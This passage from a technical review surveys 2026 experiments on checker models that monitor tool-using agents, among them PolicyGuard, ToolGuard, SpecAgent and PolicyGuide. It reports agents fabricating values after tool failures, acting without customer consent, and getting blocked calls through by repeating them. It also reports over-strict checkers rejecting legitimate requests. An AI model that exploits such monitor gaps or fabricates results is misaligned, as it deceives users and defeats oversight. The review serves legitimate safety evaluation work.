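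*Replayable Financial Agents* defines support as the share of an answer's checkable claims that the evidence backs. This share is undefined when an answer has no checkable claims. As another safeguard, the paper suggests that the system then report "nothing to check" as a separate result instead of giving a perfect score, so the controller can treat a refusal differently from a supported answer.

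The checker shouldn't automatically reject a refusal, though. Every question in the code experiment had an answer, so every refusal was a failure, but in a live system the tool may have broken, in which case a refusal is the right reply. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that an agent whose tool has failed makes up a value, or gives a false excuse for not providing one, 10% to 25% of the time, depending on the prompt. The most important factor is whether the tool's response marks the call as failed. When it does, agents report the failure honestly. A relevance check that sends back every refusal could push the primary model towards making something up. A checker that has the tool results can return a refusal for revision when the answer was available and accept it when the tool had failed.

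### MultiVerse: judges with more to go on

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement for its model judges, but those judges had an easier task. MultiVerse is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks across simulated versions of 35 services, including Gmail, Slack and Stripe. One judge compares the agent's closing message with a human-written reference answer for the task. Another compares the agent's database changes with those of a reference solution. A third reads the full trace and applies written criteria to decide whether the agent followed its instructions.

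All three use Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a majority vote over three judgements. Human reviewers audited a sample of the verdicts:

| What the judge checks | Bad results accepted | Good results rejected | Agreement with reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing message | 6 of 38 | 2 of 62 | 92% |
| Database changes | 5 of 86 | 0 of 114 | 97.5% |
| Instructions | 0 of 47 | 0 of 53 | 100% |

For the closing messages, these counts give a kappa of about 0.83. The sample was fairly balanced between good and bad answers, so chance accounts for much less of the agreement than in the code experiment. The miss rate was still 16%, and with only 38 bad answers, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 30%. The majority vote didn't help, since a single judgement agreed with the reviewers 93% of the time. The reviewers could see the judge's verdict and explanation when they assessed the answers, which may have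 raised the agreement.

The 92% measures how well a model can compare an answer with a reference answer. A checker working before an answer goes out has no reference answer, so the ​figure doesn't predict how well it would check a new one. On the other hand, a live checker could have the trace and the database, neither of which the closing-message judge received. Yang and colleagues attribute some of the judge's wrong approvals to this missing evidence. Both of its wrong rejections involved information that the agent had given the user earlier in the conversation, which the judge couldn't read.

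The instruction judge is closer to a live checker, since it works from the trace. Some of its criteria cover support, such as whether a figure in a message comes from a document the agent retrieved. A separate review of 180 of its decisions on single criteria found that 169 were right and the other 11 were wrong rejections. It may have done well because each criterion covered one specific thing, whereas the judge in the code experiment had to decide whether every claim in an answer was supported. But people wrote the criteria for each task in advance, and a company can't do that for every customer's request.

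Even an accurate support check misses some serious errors. In one MultiVerse task, a user asks the agent to add bread rolls and croissants to a bakery customer's order, without saying how many. Gemini 3.1 Pro entered one of each, then correctly told the user that it had added both items and texted the customer. The tool results support this message, and it addresses the request, but the order should have been for six rolls and 24 croissants. The benchmark detected the mistake because it included the correct quantities. A live checker wouldn't have had them, but if it had reviewed the planned entry, it could have flagged that the user never gave any quantities.

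## Reviewing planned tool calls: two experiments

Two experiments from 2026 measured how much it helps to review planned tool calls before they run. Researchers at Apple had a checker review calls planned by a primary model of similar ability. Another group had a small model draft several steps at a time and a model about 100 times its size review them.

### One call at a time

*Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026), a paper from Apple, used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the primary model. The checker was either GPT-4o again or a small reasoning model (o3-mini or GPT-5 mini), which works through a problem in text before answering. The checker sees the conversation, the tools' documentation and the planned call, but no tool result, because the call has not run. It returns an explanation and a verdict on whether the call is wrong. If it judges the call wrong, the controller passes the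 objection to the primary model, which tries again. The loop ends when the checker approves or after a fixed number of reviews, usually two or five.

In one printed example, a user asks about the weather in New York City, and GPT-4o plans a lookup in Celsius. The checker objects that Fahrenheit is the default for American cities. GPT-4o changes the unit, and the checker approves. The user had not specified a unit, so the original call was arguably fine.

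The main benchmark was the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests single tool calls. In its relevance tasks, the model has to choose the right tool and fill in the right values. In its irrelevance tasks, none of the tools fits the request, so the model should not call any.

At first, the checker often rejected correct tool calls because they contained no answer for the user, even though there could be no answer until the call had run. This caused needless extra rounds in 23% of cases. Adding a paragraph of instructions explaining that a tool call is complete in itself reduced that to 8%.

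The best version used GPT-5 mini, at most two reviews, and instructions that another model had rewritten based on the checker's mistakes. This checker was more useful for stopping unnecessary calls than for correcting necessary ones. Accuracy rose from 90.9% to 92.5% on relevance and from 84.9% to 90.4% on irrelevance. On BFCL's harder set of tasks from outside contributors, irrelevance accuracy rose from 77.6% to 83.6%, but relevance accuracy fell from 79.2% to 78.5%.

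Ta and colleagues also tested the design on τ²-bench, with GPT-4o as both primary and checker and up to five reviews. Average success over three runs rose from 48.7% to 55.8%. The entire gain came from the telephone tasks, where success rose from 41.2% to 64.0%. Success fell by about two runs in 150 on the airline tasks and one run in 342 on the shop tasks. More detailed instructions, which stressed company policy, lowered the average to 52.9%.

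Policy violations fell from 31% to 18% of all failures, but over-verbalization, or saying too much, rose from 10% to 27%. Ta and colleagues link this rise to the checker's tendency to require more than a bare tool call. The reviews also lengthened the average conversation from 159 to 384 seconds, and a single BFCL call from 1.3 to 7.9 seconds.

### Repaired calls and spoiled calls

A checker's feedback can spoil right calls as well as repair wrong ones. Suppose 80 of 100 planned calls are right at first, and feedback repairs 30% of the wrong calls and spoils 5% of the right ones. That repairs 6 calls and spoils 4, for a net gain of 2 correct calls. If a better primary model gets 90 right at first, the same rates repair 3 calls and spoil 4.5 on average, for a net loss of 1.5.

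The repair and spoilage rates depend on the primary model as well as the checker. The checker may catch an error that the primary model then fails to fix, or it may object to a correct call that the primary model sensibly keeps. With error rate *p*, repair rate *r* and spoilage rate *s*, the change in the success rate is

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*s*.

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is positive only if *p* is greater than *s* / (*r* + *s*). In the example above, the primary model has to be wrong more than 14% of the time for the checker to help.

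Ta and colleagues measured both rates in a separate experiment on BFCL. The last column applies Vasudev and colleagues' formula to their results:

| Checker | Wrong calls repaired | Right calls spoiled | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, short instructions | 30.2% | 14.2% | 32% |
| GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 34.9% | 12.9% | 27% |
| o3-mini, detailed instructions | 36.8% | 11.7% | 24% |

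Ta and colleagues report a benefit-to-risk ratio of about 3:1 for o3-mini. But GPT-4o was already right on 90.9% of the relevance tasks. If o3-mini's rates applied to those tasks, it would correct about 3 calls in every 100 and make about 11 correct ones wrong, cutting accuracy to roughly 84%. The measured accuracy with o3-mini was 91.8%, so the rates can't describe those runs. Ta and colleagues also define the rates as shares of all test cases, but GPT-4o made far too few errors for a checker to correct 36.8 in every 100 cases.

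The comparison between checkers is also unreliable. With detailed instructions, o3-mini scored 91.0% on irrelevance and GPT-4o scored 90.4%. But in the main results, GPT-4o with detailed instructions scored 84.6% in that category, so its score varied between experiments by much more than o3-mini's lead.

Newer primary models leave fewer failures for a checker to repair. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash succeeds on 82% to 94% of tasks in most of the paper's tests on a corrected version of τ²-bench. If a model succeeds 90% of the time, a checker raises the success rate only if its spoilage rate is below a ninth of its repair rate.

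### When an accurate checker does harm

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small checker to predict, after each step, whether a run would fail. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, it rated the step from the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, a controller undid the latest step and had the primary model try again. On 100 questions that require facts from several sources, this cut the success rate from 64% to 38% when MiniMax-M2.1 was the primary model. With GLM-4.7, the rate stayed at 70%.

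Much of the harm seems to come from the interruption itself. A third model, Qwen-3-8B, succeeded 57% of the time without a checker and 51% with one. When the controller interrupted it at random, about as often as the checker had, it succeeded 49% of the time. Nearly all the spoiled runs were interrupted in the first two steps, when the model was already on course for a correct answer.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running about 50 tasks with and without the checker before deploying it. Their pilot, on simulated household tasks, correctly predicted a small gain. But the primary model succeeded on only about five of the 50 tasks in each run, so the estimated spoilage rate of 56% is very uncertain.

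A more capable checker doesn't necessarily help either. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to review actions by a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, on customer-service tasks in four domains. Average success fell from 31.7% to 22.8%. The paper's figures imply that GPT-4.1 rejected about two-thirds of the correct actions it reviewed.

They also trained two much smaller checkers, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on explanations of why particular actions were right or wrong. These had false-alarm rates of about 18% and 15%. The agent's average success rate barely changed, at 31.8% and 30.4%, but the agent became more consistent, with Pass^4 rising from 11.5% without a checker to 15.9% and 19.5%. Training on the task seems to have mattered more than the checker's size here, and PolicyGuard's test of a smaller checker is also relevant to this comparison.

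### Several steps from a smaller model

In *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a checker mainly to save time and money. Their system, SpecAgent, gives most of the work to a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. The checker is Qwen3.5-397B, which could do the whole task itself but is slower and more expensive to run.

The small model runs lookups immediately, so each new step can build on real tool results. When it plans a state-changing call, the controller holds the call and sends the draft to the large model. In the paper's main illustration, a customer wants a refund, and the small model drafts four steps:

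1. It looks up the customer.
2. It looks up the order.
3. It checks the returns policy.
4. It plans to exchange the item, and the controller holds this call.

The large model reads the four steps and the results of the lookups. It accepts the first three steps and rejects the exchange, explaining that the customer wants a refund and the order is within the 30-day limit. It also supplies a replacement call for the refund. The controller keeps the lookups, discards the exchange and runs the refund. The small model then takes over again and writes the reply.

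The large model accepts the draft's steps in order and stops at the first one that is wrong. If the second step were wrong, the controller would discard it along with the third and fourth, which might depend on it. The large model can accept a step it would not have chosen itself, as long as the step is a valid way to proceed. If company policy requires the customer's explicit consent for a state-changing call, the large model's instructions require it too, and implied consent is not enough.

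When a rejected call has no simple replacement, for instance because the repair takes several calls, the large model takes one turn as the primary model. Whether the large model supplies a replacement or takes a turn, its own step runs without a second review. On τ²-bench, the controller also accepts six steps in a row without review if none of them changes the database.

### Why reading a draft is faster than writing one

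A language model writes one token at a time, and the hardware has to load the model's active parameters from memory for each one. When the model reads a draft, it can process many tokens together, so reviewing five steps and writing a short verdict can take much less time than writing the steps.

Wang and colleagues estimate the saving with a simple model. Let *p* be the chance that the large model accepts a step, *n* the number of steps in a draft, *v* the length of a verdict relative to a step that the large model writes itself, and *q* the chance that a rejection needs a separate turn. The large model's work per completed step, compared with doing everything itself, is

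*v*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*ⁿ) + *q*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the work of producing a verdict, divided by the number of steps that each review completes, including any repaired step. The second is the work of separate repair turns. Suppose each draft has five steps, a verdict is as long as a step, and a separate repair turn follows half of all rejections. If the large model accepts 90% of steps, it does about 29% of the work it would do alone. If it accepts 50%, it does about 77%.

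The experiments covered the airline and shop tasks from τ²-bench, long business workflows from AutomationBench, and food-delivery tasks from VitaBench:

| Tasks | Success: small model alone | Success: SpecAgent | Success: large model alone | Seconds: small model alone | Seconds: SpecAgent | Seconds: large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 80.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 70 | 126 | 305 |
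| Shop | 80.4% | 87.7% | 88.6% | 46 | 88 | 162 |
| Business workflows | 6.8% | 10.5% | 15.2% | 60 | 175 | 307 |
| Food delivery | 34.0% | 44.5% | 48.0% | 86 | 135 | 197 |

SpecAgent took 41% to 69% as long as the large model alone. But it needed 30% to 87% more computation, because the large model had to read the conversation again for its reviews and repairs. On a heavily loaded server, where computation rather than memory is the bottleneck, the extra computation could reduce the time saved.

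On the airline tasks, SpecAgent scored the same as the large model, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −5.3 to +5.3 points. SpecAgent could still be worse by almost as much as the small model, which scored six points below the large one. The business workflows are a harder test because the small model fails more than nine times out of ten. SpecAgent recovered less than half the gap between the two models on those tasks.

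A breakdown of the τ²-bench results roughly shows the extent of repair and spoilage. The small model alone solved 32 of the airline tasks and 70 of the shop tasks in all three attempts. SpecAgent's success rates on these were 94.8% and 96.2%, so spoilage was probably at most about 5%. Some of those failures may be due to chance, since the small model might also have failed on a fourth attempt. On the remaining tasks, the published figures imply that the small model succeeded 44% of the time for the airline and 49% for the shop. SpecAgent raised this to 70% and 74%, though part of that improvement is probably due to chance too.

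Wang and colleagues also tested SpecAgent with three large models hosted online and billed by the token. SpecAgent cost 19% to 41% less than using the large model alone, but its success rate was 9 to 13 percentage points lower. Which large model they used mattered more than whether they used SpecAgent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone solved 84.2% of the 101 tasks for $1.37, while SpecAgent with GLM-5 as the checker solved 67.3% for $5.54.

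### Who repairs the error, and what can be undone

Apple's design takes extra time to improve a primary model's results. SpecAgent is faster or cheaper than using the large model throughout, but succeeds slightly less often. We can't rank the two by their τ²-bench scores because the experiments used different primary models and possibly different versions of the benchmark. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the benchmark's March 2026 release made the score on 40 of the shop tasks depend partly on a model judge.

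The designs also differ in which model corrects a rejected call. In Apple's design, GPT-4o must correct its own call, and a checker of similar ability may share the misunderstanding that caused the error. SpecAgent's large model can write the correct call itself. When Wang and colleagues removed this option, so that every rejection required a separate turn from the large model, success on the shop tasks fell from 87.7% to 82.5%. Success fell to the same level when the large model accepted only the exact steps it would have taken.

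Apple's checker reviews almost every turn, so it can stop a mistaken lookup as well as a mistaken refund. SpecAgent's lookups have already run when the review begins. The controller can delete an unwanted result from the agent's history, but an outside service may still have a record of the request.

Replies are harder to take back. SpecAgent holds the final message for review on the business workflows and in the tests with paid models, where that message is the graded answer. But on the airline, shop and delivery tasks, replies go straight to the customer. If the small model wrongly says that an order can't be refunded and the customer gives up, no state-changing call follows, and the large model may never review the mistake. Also holding replies for review more than tripled the number of calls to the large model on the shop tasks, made conversations at least 2.5 times as long and slightly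 lowered the success rate.

Holding state-changing calls appears to be much more important. Wang and colleagues also tested an existing agent that guesses the customer's next message while waiting for it, then acts on the guess in the background. The agent's released code runs the resulting calls on the live database without checking whether the guess was right. With Qwen3.5-397B as its main model, this agent solved 48.5% of the shop tasks, compared with 88.6% for the same model working alone. Wang and colleagues think the unchecked calls plausibly explain part of the drop, though they did not investigate further.

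## PolicyGuard: checking customer-service actions against company rules

Like SpecAgent, PolicyGuard lets an agent look things up freely but holds its state-changing calls for review. A checker tests each held call against the company's written rules. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) developed the system at KAIST, a South Korean university, and the company DeepAuto.ai. They tested it on τ²-bench, mainly on the 50 airline tasks, and usually used the same model for both the agent and the checker.

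The airline agent has six state-changing tools. They book a trip, cancel it, change its flights, passengers or bags, and issue compensation certificates. Every call to these tools goes to the checker first.

### One booking without a "yes"

Suppose a customer gives a user ID and asks for a flight. The primary model searches and lists two options. The customer prefers the morning flight, and the model immediately plans the booking. It has skipped two steps the airline's rulebook requires: asking whether the customer wants travel insurance, and listing the full booking details to get an explicit "yes".

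In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found that an unprotected agent's main failure on both the airline and shop tasks was making changes without the required confirmation.

The controller holds the booking and sends the checker the planned call, the rulebook, a checklist for the booking tool, and the conversation, including tool results. The checker marks each requirement on the checklist as met or not met:

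- The customer supplied a user ID: met.
- The agent searched for flights and showed the results: met.
- The agent offered insurance, and the customer accepted or declined: not met.
- The customer confirmed after seeing all the booking details: not met.

The checker then blocks the call and writes a message of one to three sentences. Here, it would tell the primary model to offer insurance, list the details and ask for confirmation. The primary model receives the message as an error in place of the booking result. It can then ask the customer and plan the booking again.

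The checker reviews the second attempt too, so the primary model can't get a call through just by repeating it. In the code that Kang and colleagues print, the controller deletes the blocked call from the record that the checker reads, so the checker reviews the new attempt without access to its earlier objection.

PolicyGuard is instructed to trust facts such as a balance or a membership level only if a tool result confirms them. This requirement doesn't apply to a customer's consent, because the only evidence for it is what the customer wrote.

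### A checklist written by a model

GPT 5.4 wrote the checklists in advance, one for each tool. In a second pass, a model checked them against the rulebook and corrected them. Kang and colleagues then audited the corrected checklists by hand, counting 43 separate requirements in the rulebook. The checklists covered 34 of these exactly and eight partially, and missed one, a ban on changing cabin class once the customer has flown part of the trip. Two of the 48 checklist items had no basis in the rulebook, and another gave some passengers three free bags instead of four.

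Because of such errors, the checklist is only advisory. The checker also has the full rulebook, and it can pass a call that doesn't meet a checklist item if the rulebook doesn't require that item in the circumstances. When Kang and colleagues removed the rulebook and made the checklist binding, the share of calls blocked rose from 44% to 60%, and the agent's success rate on legitimate requests fell from 44% to 29%.

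The rulebook alone wasn't enough either. With GPT 5.4, a checker that had the rulebook but no checklist raised the number of tasks solved in all four attempts from 23 to 24. Adding the checklist raised it to 29.

### Three to six more airline tasks

In 24 of the 50 airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, and the agent should refuse. In the other 26, the agent should make a change after completing the required steps. The table gives the number of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts, first without a checker and then with PolicyGuard:

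| Primary and checker model | Refusals (of 24) | Legitimate changes (of 26) | All tasks (of 50) | Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 18 → 24 | 5 → 5 | 23 → 29 | 0.46 → 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 → 24 | 13 → 15 | 36 → 39 | 0.72 → 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 → 24 | 6 → 6 | 24 → 30 | 0.48 → 0.60 |

Thirteen of the 15 additional successes are refusals. PolicyGuard made all three agents refuse reliably, and it kept most of this advantage when simulated customers or tool results falsely indicated approval. It did little to help agents complete legitimate requests, and GPT 5.4 still failed at least once on 21 of the 26.

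An agent that never changed anything could pass nearly half of the benchmark's airline tasks. Yu and colleagues' agent, based on Llama-3.3-70B, rarely changed anything after they gave it fixed rules that blocked forbidden calls. The number of changes it made over 250 runs fell from 413 to 28, while its success rate rose from 23% to 47%. PolicyGuard's gains are more convincing because the number of legitimate tasks solved didn't fall with any of the three models.

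The tests used few tasks, though, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in Pass^4 is 2 to 24 percentage points for GPT 5.4 and 0 to 26 for Gemini. Sonnet had the smallest gain, so Kang and colleagues ran four more trials with and without the checker. They then compared average success instead of Pass^4 and found a gain of 4 points, with an interval of 0.5 to 7.5.

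Across the three models combined, PolicyGuard gained 20 tasks and lost five, which would be unlikely to happen by chance (*p* = 0.003). But that comparison counts the same 50 tasks three times, so it is weaker evidence than a test on 150 different tasks. On legitimate changes alone, PolicyGuard gained seven tasks and lost five, which could easily be chance.

The checker didn't improve Gemini's average success on a single attempt, which was 70.0% without it and 69.5% with it. Pass^4 rose because the agent now succeeded every time on some tasks that it had previously solved only some of the time.

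PolicyGuard brought almost no gain on the shop and telephone tasks, which Kang and colleagues tested only with GPT 5.4. With it, the agent solved 69 of 114 shop tasks in all four attempts, up from 68, and 23 of 114 telephone tasks, up from 22. Only seven shop tasks called for a refusal, and the agent already handled six of them reliably without PolicyGuard.

The checker added about one cent to the average cost of an airline conversation. The delay was more noticeable, averaging 13 seconds per task with GPT 5.4, 19 with Sonnet and 45 with Gemini.

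### ToolGuard: the rulebook as code

Kang and colleagues also compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, a system from IBM Research that turns a rulebook into Python code. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, explain how it works:

1. A language model links each rule to the tools it governs and writes examples of permitted and forbidden requests. A person can correct the results.
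2. A model turns the examples into software tests and writes a guard, a short program that decides whether to allow a call. It revises the guard until the guard passes the tests or the model runs out of attempts.
3. In live use, the guard runs before the tool. If the planned call breaks a rule, the agent gets an explanation and has to revise its plan.

A language model writes the guard, but the guard runs without one, so the same call with the same data always gets the same verdict.

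Zwerdling and colleagues tested ToolGuard on 22 airline tasks in which the customer's request broke the rules, and the average success rate rose from 45% to 68.5%. These tasks included no legitimate requests, so they couldn't measure how often ToolGuard would wrongly block one. Wrongful blocking may be a problem, because the generated guards failed more often on permitted requests than on forbidden ones when the researchers ran them through 61 hand-written tests.

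Kang and colleagues included the legitimate requests and found that wrongful blocking outweighed the benefit for two of the three models:

| Model | No checker | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 23 | 26 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 | 29 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 22 | 30 |

*Airline tasks completed in all four attempts, out of 50.*

With Sonnet, ToolGuard achieved all 24 refusals but cut legitimate changes from 13 to five. It blocked 71% to 79% of the planned changes, depending on the model, while PolicyGuard blocked 37% to 58%. ToolGuard also lengthened conversations more. Kang and colleagues attribute this to its fixed error messages, which led agents to retry blindly, while PolicyGuard's messages named the missing step.

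The two teams disagree about whether ToolGuard can use the conversation. Zwerdling and colleagues say a guard can consult the chat history, for instance to check whether the customer consented, but Kang and colleagues found no access to it in the public code. According to PyPI's *Policy adherence code generation for guarding AI agent tools*, the current library gives the guard the tool's name, its arguments and a way to call other tools, but not the conversation. The comparison may therefore reflect missing information more than the merits of code-based guards.

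Yu and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. Their system, NOMOS, also turns a rulebook into fixed rules, but it takes facts from the customer's messages, such as whether the customer has confirmed, as well as from tool results. They tested NOMOS and their own version of PolicyGuard's model checker on the airline tasks, with a 26-billion-parameter model as the agent. The model checker passed 174 planned changes and refused 173. The agent's average success rate was 47.2% with the model checker and 47.6% with the fixed rules. The agent solved 38% of the tasks in all five attempts with the model checker and 32% with the fixed rules, a difference that could be due to chance. Conversations took 74% longer with the model checker.

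Each team compared its own system with a rival's that it had set up itself, so neither comparison is neutral. Fixed rules can also block permitted actions even when the information they check is correct. The airline forbids changing basic economy flights but allows upgrading to a better cabin on the same flights. Both changes use the same tool, and NOMOS blocked the upgrades too.

### The same model twice, and a smaller model

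PolicyGuard's checker is usually the same model as the primary, so the second call may be unnecessary. Kang and colleagues tested an alternative in which GPT 5.4 reviewed its own planned changes. Before each change ran, the controller returned it to the primary model with the same rulebook and checklist and asked the model to check it again.

Self-review raised Pass^4 from 0.46 (23 tasks) to 0.50 (25 tasks), and the separate checker raised it to 0.58 (29 tasks). All of the improvement came from the 24 tasks where the agent should refuse. It handled 18 of them reliably without any review, 20 with self-review and 24 with the separate checker. It completed five of the 26 legitimate changes in all three setups.

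The separate call therefore seems to help, even when it uses the same model. But it differed from self-review in two ways. The separate checker made a fresh judgement in its own prompt, and the controller enforced its verdict, whereas in self-review the model that had planned the change also made the final decision. Either difference could explain the four extra tasks. Kang and colleagues also tried only one way of asking for self-review, with one model.

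They also replaced the checker with GPT 5.4-mini, a cheaper model, while keeping GPT 5.4 as the primary. Pass^4 rose to 0.52 (26 tasks), a gain half as large as with the full-size checker. But the smaller model was faster, taking a median of 2.6 seconds to approve a call, compared with 7.9 for GPT 5.4. The average task took hardly any longer than it did without a checker.

The smaller checker depended on the checklist. When it had only the rulebook, the agent reliably solved 22 tasks, one fewer than with no checker. The agent also did worse when Yu and colleagues used a smaller, local model as the checker in their version of PolicyGuard. It solved 16% of the tasks in all five attempts, compared with 20% for an unprotected agent.

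In the CAST experiment, by contrast, small checkers trained on customer service did better than GPT-4.1. GPT 5.4-mini had no such training, only its instructions. A small checker may need either that training or a good checklist.

Weakening the primary model had the opposite effect on the gain. When GPT 5.4-mini was both the primary model and the checker, the number of tasks solved in all four attempts rose from 10 to 18. A weaker primary model makes more forbidden calls, so even a weaker checker has more to catch.

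### What the call alone can't show

To test how much the conversation matters, Kang and colleagues hid all messages between the customer and the agent from a checker that had the rulebook but no checklist. The checker still received the planned call and the record of earlier tool calls and their results.

When the rulebook-only checker was not given the conversation, none of the 104 simulations of legitimate tasks succeeded (four attempts at each of 26 tasks). When it was given the conversation, 27 succeeded. That was still a poor result, since about 45 succeeded with no checker and 46 with the full version of PolicyGuard.

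The result follows from the rules, which require an explicit "yes" for every change, and from the checker's instruction to treat a required step as not done if there is no evidence of it. A checker instructed to assume the step was done would have let through bookings that nobody had agreed to.

This checker still had a respectable overall score because it got 23 of the 24 refusal tasks right in all four attempts, which gives a Pass^4 of 0.46 on the full set of 50. The agent with no checker had the same score, even though the agent with this checker could never complete a legitimate request.

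Kang and colleagues express the underlying problem as a theorem. Let *a* be a planned call, *h* the history before it, and *p*(*h*, *a*) the probability that the call follows the rules given that history. The checker should pass the call if this probability is at least some threshold *τ*. Now suppose that the same call can follow two histories:

*p*(*h*⁺, *a*) ≥ *τ* > *p*(*h*⁻, *a*).

The checker should pass the booking in *h*⁺, where the customer has confirmed it, and block it in *h*⁻, where the customer hasn't. A checker that receives only *a* has identical input in both cases, so it must return the same verdict and will be wrong in one of them.

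The error from checking only the call depends on how often each history occurs. If 80 of 100 identical booking calls follow a "yes" and 20 do not, a checker that sees only the call can pass them all and miss 20 violations, or block them all and stop 80 legitimate bookings. If it gives a probability, its best estimate that a call is legitimate is 0.8 every time. The squared error is then 0.04 for each of the 80 legitimate bookings and 0.64 for each of the other 20, an average of 0.16. A checker that could also read the "yes" would have an error of zero.

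In general, the lowest average squared error that a call-only checker can reach is

E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + E[Var(*p* | *a*)].

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history. The second is the uncertainty added by hiding the history, measured by how much the probability varies among histories that lead to the same call. In the booking example, the first term is zero and the second is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A better model or a cleverer program can't reduce the second term, because the necessary information isn't in the input.

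How much this matters depends on the rulebook. Kang and colleagues classify 29 of the airline's 43 requirements as impossible to check from the tool call alone. By their labels, 10 of these need only a database lookup, which ToolGuard's code can do. The other 19 depend at least partly on what the customer and the agent said.

### Block rates and recall

Kang and colleagues also counted verdicts on individual calls. In this table, recall is the share of planned changes blocked in tasks where the agent should have refused:

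| Model | PolicyGuard: calls blocked | PolicyGuard: recall | ToolGuard: calls blocked | ToolGuard: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 109 of 247 (44%) | 14 of 14 | 173 of 234 (74%) | 12 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96 of 259 (37%) | 3 of 4 | 205 of 261 (79%) | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 182 of 315 (58%) | 18 of 19 | 155 of 218 (71%) | 5 of 16 |

PolicyGuard blocked fewer calls than ToolGuard and had higher recall with every model. But the agents attempted few changes in the refusal tasks, so the recall figures are imprecise. For Sonnet, recall was three out of four, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 30% to 95%.

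The labels are also approximate, because each call inherits the label of its task. Any change in a refusal task counts as a violation, and any change in a legitimate task counts as allowed. If the customer asks for a permitted booking and the agent forgets to get a "yes" first, the checker is right to block the call, but the block counts as a false alarm.

With GPT 5.4, 95 of PolicyGuard's 109 blocks occurred in legitimate tasks, which gives a false-alarm rate of 41% if all 95 are counted as false alarms. Many of them were probably justified or easy to recover from, since the agent completed as many legitimate tasks as before.

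Kang and colleagues read some of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. With Gemini, the checker blocked a change after the customer had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", because this was not the literal word "yes". The agent completed that task in all four attempts without a checker, but in only one with PolicyGuard. In another task, the customer had already declined insurance, but the checker required a formal offer with the price and benefits. Successful attempts at that task fell from four to two. Some checklist items were stricter than the rulebook in the same way.

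The two misses in the table had a different cause. In both, the checker accepted a claim from the primary model, despite the instruction to trust only tool results. One claim was that a gift card would cover a fare difference, and the other was that a certain flight existed on the requested date. The airline's software rejected both calls, so neither did any damage, and the benchmark still scored both tasks as successes.

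A conversation therefore contains both the customer's consent and the primary model's unsupported claims. Anthropic chose to hide some of the context from the checker in Claude Code, its programming agent.

PolicyGuard also let the agent make many changes without a required lookup, such as cancelling a reservation without first retrieving its details. In legitimate tasks, such changes made up 29% of GPT 5.4's completed changes, down from 34% without a checker. The share fell from 15% to 4% for Sonnet and from 18.5% to 16% for Gemini.

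### Promises and skipped steps

PolicyGuard's checker runs only when the primary model plans a state-changing call, so it doesn't review lookups. It also doesn't run if the agent promises a customer a $100 refund but never calls the tool that issues it. The customer may rely on that promise, and the company may have to honour it or explain why it won't. This kind of checker also can't catch an agent that wrongly does nothing, a limitation that Zwerdling and colleagues also acknowledge for ToolGuard.

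This gap is clearest in the telephone tasks. In Barres and colleagues' version, the customer has 15 tools for changing settings on the phone, and the agent has six for changing the company's records. To fix a connection, the agent often has to diagnose the fault, tell the customer which setting to change and then test whether the change worked. The agent can do these steps in the wrong order without making any state-changing calls itself.

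Two months after publishing PolicyGuard, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) examined this problem in *PolicyGuide*. They found that 27 of the 50 requirements in the telephone company's documents specify the order of steps, compared with two in the airline's rulebook and one in the shop's.

Two of the authors then wrote criteria for the correct procedure on 40 telephone tasks and applied them to four runs of each. A run passed only if it solved the problem and followed every required step in order. Without a checker, 28 of 160 runs passed (17.5%). With PolicyGuard, 21 of 160 passed (13.1%). Blocking a later action couldn't repair a step the agent had already skipped.

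Their new system, PolicyGuide, turns the rulebook into a flow chart and runs the checker each time the customer writes, before the agent replies. The checker works out which step each request has reached and tells the agent what to do next. This raised the share of correctly conducted runs to 56%. On the full set of 114 telephone tasks, the agent solved 70 in all four attempts with PolicyGuide and 23 with PolicyGuard. On the 50 airline tasks, where order matters less, it solved 31 with PolicyGuide and 29 with PolicyGuard, a difference that could be due to chance.

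The additional reviews make conversations more than five times as long as with no checker, and cost 34 to 56 cents per task. PolicyGuide is also less strict about state-changing calls. It stops the first unauthorised call after each customer message, but lets the call through if the agent immediately tries again.

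## Warning, blocking or stopping when a check fails

PolicyGuard blocks a forbidden change every time the agent plans it, while PolicyGuide allows it if the agent immediately tries again. Two 2026 experiments isolate the effect of such choices. Both use fixed rules instead of a checker model, so only the response to a violation differs between settings.

### Seven models under the same rules

In the first experiment, Elkoussy and Perez had seven models carry out step-by-step procedures with simple arithmetic tools. In one task, the agent fetches a list of numbers, passes each even number to one tool and each odd number to another, and adds up the results with a fourth tool. The longest tasks take 50 calls. The rules cover which tools the agent must call, in what order, how often and with what values. Each model did 360 runs in each of three settings. In the no-intervention setting, the rules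 serve only to score the finished run. Block-and-warn lets a blocked call through if the model immediately repeats it, and soft-block ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

In the table, compliance is the share of rules that a run satisfied, with extra weight on rules about the order and number of calls. An answer is correct if the final number is right. All figures are percentages.

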